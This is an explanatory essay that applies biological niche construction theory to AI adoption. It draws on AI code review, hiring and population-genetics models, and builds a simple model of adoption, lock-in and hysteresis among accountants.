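# Can AI Reshape Its Environment Until That Environment Requires More AI?

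## What niche construction is and how the idea applies to AI

Using AI for one task can create a second task that people also give to AI. At Anthropic, which makes the coding assistant Claude Code, the amount of code per engineer had grown 200% in a year by March 2026, and checking that code had become a bottleneck. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes the remedy, a team of AI agents that examines nearly every proposed change before a person decides whether to approve it. The general question is whether AI use changes workloads, software, institutions and human skills in ways that make further use more attractive or hard to avoid.

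Biologists call loops of this kind niche construction. Richard Lewontin pointed out in the 1970s and 1980s that organisms make some of the conditions they adapt to, and John Odling-Smee named the process in 1988. *An introduction to niche construction theory* (Laland, Matthews and Feldman, 2016) defines it as organisms modifying their own and each other's evolutionary niches. A niche in this sense is the sum of the selection pressures on a population, not a particular place. A selection pressure is any feature of the surroundings that makes one trait or practice spread faster than another.

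### Beavers and earthworms

When a beaver dams a stream, it creates a pond. Living beside a pond instead of running water changes which traits are advantageous, including traits that may have nothing to do with building dams. Laland and colleagues mention social behaviour and vulnerability to disease. The dam, pond and lodge can also outlast the beavers that made them, so young beavers inherit a pond as well as genes. The pond is an ecological inheritance, which means changed surroundings that pass to later generations, whether or not those generations made the changes.

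Earthworms do the same thing more slowly. Their burrowing alters the structure and chemistry of the soil, and *Evolution of Complex Niche-Constructing Behaviors and Ecological Inheritance of Adaptive Structures* describes how these changes build up over generations until later worms live under selection pressures that their ancestors created. Worms still have freshwater-type kidneys, which should be a handicap on dry land, but worked soil keeps water within their reach, so the kidneys still work. An orb-web spider also changes its surroundings, but its web falls apart too soon for the next generation to inherit it.

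Laland and colleagues apply the term niche construction when an organism significantly modifies environmental conditions and the modification influences selection pressures on some recipient, which may be the same species or another one. To show that niche construction has affected evolution, a biologist must also find a population that evolved in response, and nobody has yet done so for many nests and burrows. With AI, too, evidence of a changed environment falls just as far short of demonstrating a response.

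### The same parts in the adoption of AI

Practices and AI systems both vary. An engineer can review code alone or with an AI reviewer, and an applicant can write a cover letter with or without a chatbot. AI systems also come in many versions. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), a formal treatment of how AI systems evolve, modified models or agents correspond to biological offspring, and evaluations that retain some candidates and drop others correspond to reproductive success. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) covers both practices and systems, since AI changes how cultural traits arise and spread while people select among AI systems. Practices matter most for the question of dependence, and the quantity to track is adoption, the share of a population that uses AI for a given task.

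Benefits, rules and competition determine which ways of working spread. People keep a way of working that benefits them, or copy a colleague whose way brings greater benefits. An employer can require a tool or forbid it. A firm that checks everything by hand may lose customers to one that ships sooner. *Why developmental niche construction is not selective niche construction* defines the selective niche by whatever determines the relative fitness of competing types. Because fitness is relative, AI assistance can spread without improving if working without it gets worse.

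Workloads, software and skills are the surroundings that change, and shops may be changing too. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) studied the online marketplace Etsy and found large-scale evidence consistent with sellers' surroundings shifting to suit AI agents after ChatGPT's release. The evidence is observational, so other causes are possible.

Some of these changes persist, and newcomers inherit them. A programmer who has never used a coding assistant may join a firm that already plans its backlog and deadlines on the assumption that programmers use one. A question that someone asks a chatbot and then forgets is more like the spider's web, because it leaves little for newcomers to inherit.

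Unaided skill, meaning how well a person performs a task without AI, fits the scheme less neatly because it is part of the user, whereas a beaver's surroundings are outside the animal. The idea still applies if the practice of using AI is what spreads and the user's abilities are part of its environment. But the inheritance is then mainly from a person's past to the same person's future. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, calls this individual memory. For example, of two people who use AI identically today, one may have years of independent practice to draw on and the other none.

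Biologists dispute whether niche construction is an evolutionary process in its own right, which is another reason to be cautious about applying the term to AI. In *The Niche Construction Perspective*, several sceptics and one advocate agreed that the theory isn't strictly needed to make predictions about the natural world, but the advocate argued that frameworks lead people to ask questions they would otherwise ignore. Likewise, calling a backlog of code a constructed niche explains nothing until someone specifies what changed, for whom, and how much the change increased the benefit of using AI.

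### Who does the constructing

At Anthropic, the niche constructor could be the engineers who submit the code, the company that builds the tools, or Claude Code itself, which edits the files. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls agents such as Claude Code niche constructors because they reshape the codebases they work on and so create openings for their own later work. The paper describes an intensification of existing trends, but not a sudden reorganisation of the field. It also distinguishes systems that modify their operating environments from systems that rewrite their own architectures and objectives, and held that AI had not yet crossed that boundary.

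A reshaped codebase is a changed environment, but it doesn't necessarily favour AI, because a tidier codebase may help a human programmer just as much.

It seems better to identify who or what is reshaping the environment separately for each change. Users increase the workload, AI makers set prices and decide which products exist, and AI agents edit the software. "AI reshapes its environment" is shorthand for all of these together.

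Niche construction doesn't require the AI to intend anything. The standard definition, which *Lifespan Development Seen through Niche Construction Theory* quotes, covers changes that organisms make through their metabolism as well as through their activities and choices. Laland and colleagues give the example of desert snails that eat lichens growing inside rock. This produces soil that supports a whole ecosystem, although making soil is not an adaptation of the snails. An engineer who submits a very large code change is likewise trying to finish a feature and has no plan to make AI review necessary. AI companies can have such plans, and Anthropic sells its AI reviewer for an average of $15 to $25 a review. The loop can run without commercial intent, though such intent may speed it up.

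The people who have to adapt to a change are often not the ones who made it. In hiring, for example, recruiters now process roughly 291 applications per hire, up from about 100 in early 2021, according to Walker (2026) in *The job application got faster. The job search got worse*. Causes include chatbots that fill in forms and one-click application buttons. Recruiters did not write those applications, and applicants who still write every letter by hand have to compete with them.

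A changed environment also does not dictate how people respond. Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026) reports a poll of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers. It found that 52% of employers had introduced AI interviews, while 57% of recruiters had added another interview with a human. (The pollster, Greenhouse, sells hiring software.) In software, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 people at a large company that found no link between using AI for review and having less difficulty keeping up. The survey cannot establish cause, since the most overloaded teams may be the quickest to try an AI reviewer, but it is a reason not to assume that AI is the only response, or even a sufficient one, to the work AI creates.

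### Earlier applications to technology

Philosophers and innovation researchers had applied niche construction to technology before the current wave of AI. According to *Rethinking Disruptive Technologies*, Schot and Geels (2007) used it to analyse how radical technical change brings new rules for making and regulating a technology, and Krueger and Osler (2019) treated the internet as a niche that shapes its users while they shape it. The economist Clayton Christensen popularised the term "disruptive technology" for innovations that upset existing markets. The paper proposes that such technologies disrupt niches. It defines a technological niche disruption as a process in which technology interrupts or overturns the settled way a person or group deals with their surroundings.

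Technological disruption can happen on very different scales. Control of fire changed human diets and bodies over evolutionary time. The mechanical ventilator kept hearts beating in patients with no brain activity, so doctors had to develop the concept of brain death. A phone notification breaks one person's concentration for a minute or two and may barely affect the person at the next desk, which is why the paper treats disruption as a relation between a technology and particular people. It adds that technologies mostly result from other people's niche construction, and that disruption does the most harm to those with the fewest resources for adapting.

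The paper rates disruptions by depth, range, pace, reversibility and meaningfulness, and places generative AI high on all five. Its view that the impact of AI is unlikely to reverse is a judgement that isn't based on a model or measurement. Disruption also differs from the loop at Anthropic. It forces people to adapt, but their adaptation need not involve more of the technology that caused it. For example, doctors adapted to the ventilator by redefining death.

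Other authors have applied the idea to knowledge and culture. *Technology Design for Epistemic Niche Construction in the AI Era* looks at the tools and habits that sustain knowledge work, and says that AI may enrich them as well as erode them. Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, describes language models as products of culture that now influence it by filtering and recombining what people read. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) suggests that AI systems may favour cultural items that AI can easily understand and transmit.

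### Two stable states in a noisy restaurant

A few ideas from the study of dynamical systems help determine whether a loop like this can trap anyone. They can be illustrated with a restaurant that has bare walls, where the noise of conversation makes everyone speak louder, which adds more noise.

Suppose forty people are dining and speaking quietly. Someone laughs loudly, voices rise for a moment, and the room settles again. Quiet is a stable state because the room returns to it after a small disturbance. But if the same forty people were all shouting, each would have to keep shouting to be heard, so loud is also a stable state. The room is bistable because it has two stable states under the same conditions, and which one it is in depends on what happened earlier in the evening. There is a tipping point between the two states. If three tables start shouting, they soon give up, but if eight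 do, the rest have to join in and the room becomes loud on its own.

If twenty more guests arrive, bringing the total to sixty, quiet talk becomes impossible and the room turns loud. The shouting continues after those twenty leave, and it may stop only when the number has fallen to twenty-five, after thirty-five departures in all. This is hysteresis, where undoing an effect takes a larger change than the one that caused it.

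If carpets and curtains absorbed some of the sound, guests would still raise their voices a little to be heard over each other, but they would settle at one moderate level for any given number of guests. So a loop can reinforce itself and still have only one stable state.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Discussions of dependence on AI often run together three claims: that adoption reinforces itself, that it locks in, and that dependence becomes irreversible.

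AI adoption reinforces itself if it makes further adoption more rewarding. Growth in the number of users is not enough to show this, because AI has also become more capable, and a better product can spread without such feedback. The evidence has to show that adoption changed something and that the change increased the advantage of using AI over doing without it. Adoption may also have effects that make further adoption less rewarding. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) includes two opposing effects: the loss of unaided skill, which makes AI relatively more attractive, and crowding, which is the fall in the value of AI-assisted work as more people produce similar work. The basic version of the model has two stable states only where the loss of skill outweighs crowding by enough.

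Lock-in is a state that persists after the original reason for entering it has gone. People who keep using AI because it still serves them better are not locked in. Evidence of lock-in would be people continuing to use AI after that advantage disappears, not widespread use alone. So far, this has been shown mostly in models. Frigerio and colleagues show that restoring an earlier benefit of AI need not restore the earlier population, and Lambiotte finds that people may still depend on AI after a temporary increase in its appeal, such as from a price drop, has ended.

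Irreversible dependence is lock-in that no available measure can undo within a stated time. Hysteresis, if anything, suggests that dependence can be reversed, because a hysteresis loop has a return branch. In the model of Frigerio and colleagues, the population goes back to independent work if the benefit of AI falls far enough. Lambiotte accordingly writes of adoption that is "difficult to reverse". Anyone who claims that dependence is irreversible has to name the measures, such as retraining or hiring, and the number of years allowed, and then show that those measures fail within that time.

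Jansson gives the example of Sweden, where people drove on the left until 1967. Most cars were imported, so most had the steering wheel on the left too, which gave drivers a poor view when overtaking. No driver could have switched sides alone, but everyone switched together when the country changed the rule.

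## How biologists model organisms that change their own selection pressures

A beaver's dam can change the value of traits unrelated to dam building. *The evolutionary consequences of niche construction* (Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman, 1996) represents this with a model of two genes, called a two-locus model because a locus is a gene's position on a chromosome. One gene, E, influences how much an organism changes a resource in its surroundings. The other, A, has no effect on the resource, but the amount of the resource determines whether carrying A is an advantage.

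*Niche Construction* (Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman, 1996) gives a hypothetical example in which one earthworm gene affects how worms process soil or line their burrows, and another affects how much mucus their skin secretes. The altered soil then changes how much mucus is best for the worms.

### The resource equation and the fitness terms

In the 1996 model, the amount of the resource, R, depends only on the organisms. It equals the average share of constructors over the last n generations. But most resources also come and go on their own, as rain fills a pond and the sun dries it out. The same three authors added this in *Evolutionary consequences of niche construction and their implications for ecology* (1999). If x is the share of the population that constructs, the resource in generation t is

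Rₜ = λ₁Rₜ₋₁ + λ₂xₜ + λ₃

Here λ₁ is the fraction of the resource that survives from the previous generation, λ₂ is the strength of construction, and λ₃ is the renewal that would happen anyway. R always lies between 0 and 1. For organisms that use up the resource, the λ₂ term disappears and the surviving fraction shrinks as x grows.

Suppose that λ₁ = 0.7, λ₂ = 0.2 and λ₃ = 0.1. R then settles at one third if no one constructs, at one half if a quarter of the population does, and at 1 if everyone does.

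Each organism carries two copies of the second gene, so there are three genotypes: AA, Aa and aa. Each genotype's fitness is the sum of a fixed part, which reflects selection from everything else in the environment, and a part that depends on the resource. The resource adds εR to the fitness of AA, ε√(R(1 − R)) to that of Aa, and ε(1 − R) to that of aa, where ε is the strength of the effect. If ε is positive, a plentiful resource favours A and a scarce one favours a.

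The same equations work if E is a learned practice instead of a gene. Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman (2001) illustrate this in *Cultural niche construction and human evolution* with ε = 0.3 and outside selection that favours A, which gives the following fitnesses.

| Genotype | Fitness | At R = 0.1 | At R = 0.5 | At R = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1.1 + 0.3R | 1.13 | 1.25 | 1.37 |
| Aa | 1 + 0.3√(R(1 − R)) | 1.09 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
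| aa | 0.9 + 0.3(1 − R) | 1.17 | 1.05 | 0.93 |

At R = 0.5, the resource adds the same amount to the fitness of all three genotypes, so A outcompetes a because the rest of the environment favours it. At R = 0.1, the resource makes aa the fittest genotype despite this outside selection, and a can then reach fixation, replacing A completely.

It doesn't always do so, because Aa does worse than either AA or aa when the resource is this scarce. When either allele is rare, almost all of its copies are in Aa individuals, so it dies out. With these numbers, the population is therefore bistable whenever R stays below about 0.24. The exact figures, including the switch in the resource's effect at one half, come from the formulas the modellers chose, not from measurements of any species.

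### Evolution that continues after its cause has gone

Suppose everyone has constructed for long enough that R = 1, and then all stop at once. With the values of λ above, R falls to 0.8 in the next generation, then to 0.66, 0.56 and 0.49. The resource therefore keeps favouring A for three generations after the last constructor. The delay would be longer if more of the resource survived each generation.

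Odling-Smee and colleagues expected that if selection on the worms' burrowing gene weakened or reversed, the mucus gene would keep evolving in its original direction for some generations. Biologists call this evolutionary momentum. They also expected inertia, meaning that a population that has reached a stable state may need more time, or stronger selection, to leave it.

The delay can also eliminate the version of the gene that will later be useful, because selection may keep removing it while the resource is still building up. In the 2001 model, where a weak preference spreads the practice slowly, Laland and colleagues found that A could fall below one copy in ten million before selection began to favour it. A small population would have lost A by then, and only a new mutation or an immigrant could bring it back.

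So momentum by itself is temporary, since R eventually returns to one third. But if a variant is lost before then, that loss can persist.

A self-reinforcing loop also needs construction to reward the constructors, and in the basic model it doesn't. In a population that mixes freely, and where children copy their parents without preferring either practice, the resource changes how common A is but barely affects how common E is. Constructors may happen to carry A more often than others, but this association fades within a few generations.

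### How a practice can spread with the conditions it creates

Kwa-speaking farmers in West Africa changed selection on a gene through a learned practice, clearing rainforest to grow yams. The clearings left more standing water where malaria-carrying mosquitoes could breed. The sickle-cell allele (a version of the gene) then became more common, because one copy of it protects against malaria. Rainfall also affects standing water, so the number of yam farmers alone would not predict how common the allele is. This was one reason to give the resource, here standing water, its own equation.

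Unlike genetic inheritance, learning lets people prefer one practice to another. In the 2001 model, the constructors' practice would die out if only a quarter of children with one constructing parent took it up, even if constructors had a fitness of 1.1 and everyone else had 0.9. A preference for a harmful practice can likewise make it spread.

Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2011), in *Runaway cultural niche construction*, asked whether a costly practice could spread through the conditions it creates, without such a preference. They simulated 3,600 individuals on a grid of 60 by 60 cells, each with its own level of the resource. Each individual mated with one of its eight nearest neighbours, and offspring settled close by. The practice E raised the local level of the resource, and higher levels favoured allele A. They used the same values of λ as above.

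At the start, the constructing practice (E) and the allele that benefits from the resource (A) are scattered at random. By chance, a few constructors end up next to each other, and the resource builds up around them, where A does well. Because offspring stay near their parents, A and E increasingly occur in the same individuals, so when A spreads, E spreads with it. Geneticists call this hitchhiking. It resembles Ronald Fisher's account of runaway sexual selection, in which a mating preference becomes more common because the animals that have it also tend to carry the ornament it favours.

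A cluster of constructors has to reach a critical size before it can spread through the population. Offspring from both sides move into a border zone around the cluster. The ring of non-constructors outside this zone is longer than the ring of constructors inside it, so more non-constructors move in, which tends to shrink a small cluster. As the cluster grows, the two rings become nearly equal in length and the disadvantage fades. Past the critical size, the cluster usually keeps growing until the whole population constructs.

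The practice spread most readily when it carried little or no disadvantage. It could still spread at a 5% disadvantage, though less often. At 10%, populations living in clusters had almost the same results as a control population in which anyone could mate with anyone.

The favoured gene, A, could spread despite a larger fitness loss than the practice could. When the practice did not reduce fitness, it usually carried A to fixation even if A reduced fitness by more than 5%. If children also had a modest preference for the practice, A could overcome a disadvantage of 10% or more. This happened in the freely mixing population too. The environment can therefore make an adaptation worth having despite its fitness loss, even without clusters, but a practice that reduces fitness needs clusters to hitchhike.

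The outcome depended heavily on starting conditions. In some cases, changing the initial frequency of the allele or the practice by 0.1 turned likely extinction into near-certain fixation. Rendell and colleagues also note that they concentrated on parameter values where the effect could occur, and that it does not occur at others. It did not occur, for example, when the probability of learning from someone other than a parent exceeded 0.8, because the practice and the gene were no longer passed on together.

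Another version of the model included a gene that strengthened construction, as a larger brain might. The gene spread by hitchhiking only if construction was initially weak. If construction was strong from the start, it saturated the resource too soon, and A and E took over before the new gene could become associated with them.

Dairy farming is a likely real example. Keeping cattle makes milk available, which favours people who can digest it as adults, and a population of milk drinkers then depends more on cattle. *The Anthropocene condition* describes foragers who deplete their preferred prey, which rewards skill at catching a wider range of species, which they then deplete as well. In this loop, dependence can grow even if the food supply doesn't improve.

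### Why a constructor has to keep enough of the benefit

Niche construction takes effort, and neighbours who build nothing may benefit from it. *Diversity, Dilemmas, and Monopolies of Niche Construction* (Krakauer, Page and Erwin, 2009) examines how much organisms invest in niche construction at the expense of reproduction. A constructor gains an advantage only if it has a partial monopoly on what it builds.

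Whether burrow-building spreads depends on how much of a burrow's value the builder can keep to itself, as well as on the burrow's total value. Suppose building a burrow lowers fitness by 2 units and using it raises fitness by 10. If anyone can use all of it, the builder gains 8 and a freeloader gains 10, so freeloaders take over. If the builder can keep a fraction m of the value to itself, it still gains 8, but the freeloader gains only 10(1 − m). The builder then does better when m exceeds 0.2, which is the loss from building divided by the gain from use.

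Freeloaders that drive the constructors extinct may not prosper for long, because they lose the part of the niche that the constructors built. Experiments with microbes have confirmed this loss. If the habitat does not renew itself, the whole population can die out, according to *Expansion, Exploitation and Extinction*, which considers spatial separation as a remedy. Constructors that live apart from freeloaders keep more of the benefit.

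Builders can also exclude others by means other than distance. Extended Evolutionary Synthesis' *Pleiotropy allows the evolutionary maintenance of positive niche construction* proposes that the same genes may control both building and using what was built, so a freeloader without them would gain little. The benefit may also go to the builder's descendants. *Evolutionary models of niche construction*, a survey of the field, lists models in which selection favours construction that reduces fitness now because distant descendants will benefit.

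### The genes that Buchnera lost

A population that stops constructing its niche can usually start again. The bacterium *Buchnera aphidicola*, which lives inside aphid cells, is more deeply dependent because it can no longer make some amino acids and basic compounds and gets them from the aphid. In return, it makes essential amino acids that are scarce in the plant sap aphids eat. The partnership is 80 to 150 million years old, according to *Multimodal dynamic response of the Buchnera aphidicola pLeu plasmid*.

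Buchnera has lost genes for living without oxygen and for making phospholipids, the main material of cell membranes. *Reductive Evolution in Bacteria* (2001) suggests that it either imports enzymes from the aphid to make its membrane or takes in ready-made phospholipids. *The frontier between cell and organelle* reports that one strain has only 362 protein-coding genes, and attributes the shrinkage of such genomes to life in a protected, nutrient-rich environment.

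Losing a gene need not have helped the bacterium. If the host supplies a nutrient, a bacterium with a broken gene for making it does as well as any other, so selection no longer removes the broken gene. One plant that the aphid *Uroleucon ambrosiae* feeds on has sap very rich in the amino acid arginine, and this aphid's Buchnera has lost the pathway for making ornithine, a building block of arginine. The diet may be the reason, though *Sequence Conservation and Functional Constraint on Intergenic Spacers in Reduced Genomes* gives another explanation as equally possible, that the aphid took over making ornithine.

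One gene loss can also lead to others. *Testing the Domino Theory of Gene Loss in Buchnera aphidicola* examines the idea that genes depend on each other's products, so when one step in a pathway fails, the remaining steps become useless. Slightly harmful mutations also accumulate through Muller's ratchet. A lineage that doesn't exchange genes can't reassemble its least damaged genomes once they have died out. But selection still protects some functions, including the ones the aphid needs.

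A deleted gene is hard to regain because it would have to evolve again or arrive from another organism. Buchnera passes only from mother to offspring, as *Twenty-nine newly sequenced genomes and a comprehensive genome dataset* describes, so it has few chances to pick up genes from other bacteria. It also lacks recA, a gene that most bacteria use to repair DNA and splice in new pieces. Nikoh, McCutcheon and colleagues (2010), in *Bacterial Genes in the Aphid Genome*, found no functional genes from Buchnera in the aphid's chromosomes, so the aphid does not hold working copies of the lost genes either.

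*Comparative genomics of the primary endosymbiont Buchnera aphidicola in aphid hosts* compared 72 kinds of Buchnera and reported gene gains as well as losses. But it counted them by comparing living groups with each other, not with a reconstructed ancestor, so a "gain" may be a gene that one group kept and the others lost.

A lost behaviour is easier to recover if someone else still has it or has written it down. A person who has stopped doing long division can relearn it from a textbook in an afternoon, without waiting for a mutation. The loss becomes more like Buchnera's gene loss when the last teachers retire and the manuals are out of date. Gene loss has also inspired a model of people who hand their work to AI, but in that model a skill declines, and practice can rebuild it.

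### Whether the theory adds anything

Richard Dawkins had already proposed that a gene's effects can extend beyond the body. On this view, a beaver's dam is part of the animal's extended phenotype, as much a product of its genes as its teeth are. Genes for better dams spread because the dams help the beavers that carry those genes. This is ordinary natural selection, so a separate theory of niche construction seems to have nothing left to explain.

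Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman, who advocated the theory, had made a larger claim in their 2003 book, that niche construction was "a second major participant in evolution" after natural selection. *Niche Markets*, a 2004 review of the book by the ecologists Manning and Godfray, called such claims bold. A decade later, Laland debated the claim with Thomas Scott-Phillips and three other sceptics in *The Niche Construction Perspective*.

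The two-locus model gives the sceptics some support. It is a standard population genetics model with a resource added, and selection causes every change in the frequency of allele A. It produces momentum and bistability without any new evolutionary force.

Defenders reply that the extended phenotype covers only constructions that evolved because they help the genes responsible for them, although by-products can also change selection. In the grid simulations, E spreads because it happens to occur together with A. *Evolutionary significance of niche construction* describes this as selection of a trait without selection for it, so the trait is not an adaptation but still has evolutionary consequences.

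Learned behavior can also change the selection pressures on a species. British tits learned to open the foil tops of milk bottles, which gave them a new food and may have changed the selection on them, though Odling-Smee and colleagues did not know whether any evolution had followed. The birds did not need a gene for opening milk bottles to learn this. Ecological inheritance can also reach animals that don't carry the builders' genes.

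Each side may be right about a different question. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* concludes that niche construction both is and isn't an evolutionary process. In natural selection, niche construction only supplies variation for selection to act on. But when organisms adjust their surroundings in response to conditions and pass on the result without genes, niche construction changes the inherited surroundings directly. It is then an evolutionary process for those surroundings, but not for the organism's other traits.

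The objection is strongest against the claim that biology needs a new basic principle. The resource equation is useful either way, because a biologist using it has to consider how long a change lasts and what else affects it.

### What carries over to technology

Niche construction doesn't require genes. Creanza, Fogarty and Feldman (2012), in *Models of Cultural Niche Construction with Selection and Assortative Mating*, modelled cultural traits that change selection on other cultural traits. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* applies the idea to units that don't reproduce. A clear example from technology is the spread of cars, which opened up a range of new designs for rubber tyres that manufacturers quickly explored (*What is cumulative cultural evolution?*).

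The separate equation for the resource is probably the most useful part to borrow. The amount of code waiting for review depends on how many programmers use AI and how many customers want new features, much as standing water depends on both farming and rain. Without a separate measure of the backlog, researchers could easily attribute all of it to AI.

Delays also apply to AI. A company that bans coding assistants still has the code they wrote, and may need people or tools to maintain it for years. But the rates are different, and nobody has estimated the equivalent of λ₁ for a codebase. People can also change that rate on purpose, for instance by deleting the old code.

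Hitchhiking applies less well to programmers, because it depended on offspring that lived near their parents and mostly learned from them. Programmers learn from colleagues, employers and strangers on the internet, and they can drop one practice while keeping another, which an animal cannot do with its genes. Small, closed teams may resemble the grid more closely, but a whole profession seems more like the freely mixing population, where disadvantageous practices did not get the same help in spreading.

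The monopoly condition is relevant to whether a company would deliberately create more work for AI. If one company's coding assistant creates more code to review, a rival can sell the reviewer. The first company gains from the larger workload only if it can keep customers, for example by offering a reviewer that works better with its own assistant.

Fitness has no exact counterpart either. A programmer who gives up an AI tool doesn't die or have fewer children, and can switch back next week. The simplest models of technology adoption therefore replace births and deaths with people switching to whichever option benefits them more. Programmers can also look ahead and agree on rules, which people can't do with their genes.

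Reinforcing feedback also requires the changed resource to reward the trait that changed it. The basic two-locus model lacks this link because the resource rewards a different trait. Game theorists include such a link in games with environmental feedback, in which players' choices alter the payoffs they face later.

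## A minimal model of AI adoption in surroundings that AI changes

A fleet that fishes too hard depletes the stock, and once fish are scarce, hard fishing no longer covers its costs. Some boats then cut back and the stock recovers. Similarly, when many parents refuse vaccination, outbreaks return, and later parents have more reason to accept it. Games with environmental feedback model such cases with two equations, one for how common each choice is and one for the state of the surroundings.

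### Games in which choices change the payoffs

Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, started from the replicator equation, a standard description of how practices spread by copying. If x is the share of people who follow a practice, then

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (payoff from the practice − payoff from the alternative)

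where dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. The practice spreads whenever it pays better than the alternative. It spreads slowly at first, when there are few people to copy, and slowly at the end, when few are left to switch.

The usual prisoner's dilemma has fixed payoffs. Weitz and colleagues made them depend on a shared resource, such as pasture. When the resource is plentiful, a player who overuses it gets 5 if the other player shows restraint and 1 if the other player overuses it too. A player who shows restraint gets 3 and 0 in the same situations, so overuse gives the higher payoff whatever the other player does. When the resource is exhausted, the payoffs for overuse and restraint are swapped, so restraint gives the higher payoff in both situations.

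This population never settles into a steady state. Restraint spreads while the resource is poor, and the resource recovers. Overuse then becomes tempting again, and the resource runs down. If restraint restores the resource twice as fast as overuse depletes it, the population and the resource cycle around a point where a third of people show restraint and the resource is at half its maximum.

With less symmetrical payoffs, the outcome depends on how much people gain by leading a change and how much by following one. *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* (Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay, 2020) describes these incentives using a fishery. The first boat to fish hard when the stock is rich leads a gold rush, and the last boat to join in follows one. When the stock is poor, the first boat to cut back leads an environmental movement, and the last follows it. When all four incentives are positive,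 the swings in the 2016 model grow if the product of the two incentives to follow exceeds the product of the two incentives to lead, and the population stays near each extreme longer each time before it flips. If the incentives to lead have the larger product, the swings die away and a stable mixture remains.

In the 2016 model, the resource changes only because of what people do. Tilman and colleagues also let the surroundings change on their own, as when fish breed or pollution decays. Cycles then also require the surroundings to change slowly enough compared with people's choices. Otherwise the resource responds before those choices have shifted far, and the population settles.

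If nobody gains by leading a change in either direction, there are no cycles and the population is bistable. It ends up with everyone fishing hard or everyone fishing lightly, depending on where it started.

Tilman and colleagues also found that the simplest fishery never cycles. A boat's profit in that model depends on the stock and not directly on what other boats do, so following is exactly as profitable as leading. When restraint is more profitable in a poor stock and hard fishing is more profitable in a rich one, the fleet settles at a stable mixture of the two.

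### A linear illustration

Two such equations can also describe AI adoption. Imagine a profession of accountants, each of whom works either with or without AI. Adoption is x. The environment state e is 0 when clients, software and deadlines are as they were before AI, and 1 when all of them have fully adapted to it. Then

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(g + r·e)

de/dt = ε(x − e)

Here g is AI's advantage over working without it when the surroundings are unchanged, and r is how much fully changed surroundings add to that advantage. The surroundings drift towards the current level of adoption at a rate ε. Tilman and colleagues use the same equation for a pollutant that decays. At ε = 0.1 a year, about 90% of the change remains a year after everyone stops using AI.

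This is an illustration, since nobody has measured g, r or ε for any profession. Payoffs are in units of what an accountant earned without AI before anything changed, so g = −0.2 means that using AI then would have reduced those earnings by a fifth, perhaps because correcting its mistakes would have taken time.

If r is positive, AI's advantage is smallest in unchanged surroundings, where it equals g, and largest in fully changed surroundings, where it equals g + r. The signs of these two numbers determine the outcome. With r = 0.5, for example:

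| g | Advantage at e = 0 | Advantage at e = 1 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | AI wins on merit and everyone adopts it |
| −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.3 | No adoption and full adoption are both stable |
| −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.1 | AI fails and its use dies out |

So AI wins on merit if g is above 0 and fails if g is below −r. Between these values the population is bistable, because nobody gains by being the first to start using AI or the first to stop.

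The tipping point is where AI's advantage, g + r·e, is zero. This happens at e = −g/r, which is 0.4 when g = −0.2 and r = 0.5. If adoption is also 0.4, nothing changes, but a small change in either direction moves the population towards no adoption or full adoption.

Accountants can probably switch faster than their surroundings change. We can represent this by multiplying the first equation by a large constant, which doesn't move the tipping point. The state of the surroundings, e, then has to pass 0.4, and a craze may not last long enough for that to happen. If nine in ten accountants used AI for six months, e would rise from 0 to only about 0.04, and most of them would then stop using it.

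If r is negative, the feedback opposes adoption because changed surroundings make AI less rewarding. For example, clients may start to pay extra for work done by hand. With g = 0.2 and r = −0.5, adoption settles at 0.4 from any mixed starting point. It may overshoot that level first but, like the simple fishery, it doesn't keep cycling. The changing state can also be people's unaided skill, as in the model of Frigerio and colleagues.

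### What it takes to leave full adoption

Suppose g = −0.2 and r = 0.5, and everyone uses AI in fully changed surroundings. An accountant who stops would lose 0.3. A charge of 0.2 on AI use, such as a tax, would reduce that loss to 0.1. Because stopping would still leave people worse off, everyone would keep using AI and the surroundings would stay as they are. People would stop only if the charge were above 0.3.

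The charge also has to last. If a charge of 0.4 quickly reduces use to almost nothing, the surroundings revert according to

e = exp(−εt)

where t is the time since people stopped. This falls below 0.4 when εt exceeds ln 2.5, or about 0.92, so the charge must last about 0.92/ε. At ε = 0.1 a year, that is nine years. After five years, e is still 0.61. If the government lifted the charge then, AI would have an advantage of 0.10, and others would copy the few remaining users until everyone used it again.

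Leaving this state takes a larger payment than entering it, for almost twice as long, so the model has hysteresis in both the size and the duration of the payment. Starting with no adoption, a subsidy above 0.2 that quickly persuades everyone to adopt AI has to last only about five years, because the threshold of 0.4 is closer to unchanged surroundings than to fully changed ones. If regulators also restored the surroundings directly, for instance by setting longer deadlines, and so doubled ε, the payment for leaving would have to last less than five years instead of nine.

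Now suppose that the surroundings never revert. Then e stays at 1 even if nobody uses AI, and when the charge ends, AI's advantage is again 0.3. Use returns however long the charge lasted, so no temporary charge can end it permanently. The same is true if the surroundings revert only partly and e can't fall below 0.5, because e then never gets below the tipping point.

A permanent charge would still keep people from using AI, and a lasting subsidy for those who work without it might do the same. The accountants are therefore irreversibly dependent only if these measures are also unavailable.

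### Merit and constructed need

If an accountant would lose 0.3 by giving up AI, AI may have had that advantage all along, with the surroundings adding nothing (g = 0.3 and r = 0). Or AI may have had a disadvantage of 0.2 that the changed surroundings turned into an advantage of 0.3 (g = −0.2 and r = 0.5). A survey at full adoption would find in both cases that everyone uses AI and would be worse off without it.

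To tell whether people adopt AI on its merits or because AI has changed their surroundings so that they need it, researchers would have to measure AI's advantage in surroundings that have not changed. They could find accountants whose clients and deadlines are much the same as before and compare those who use AI with those who don't. Such accountants may be unusual in other ways, which would bias the comparison.

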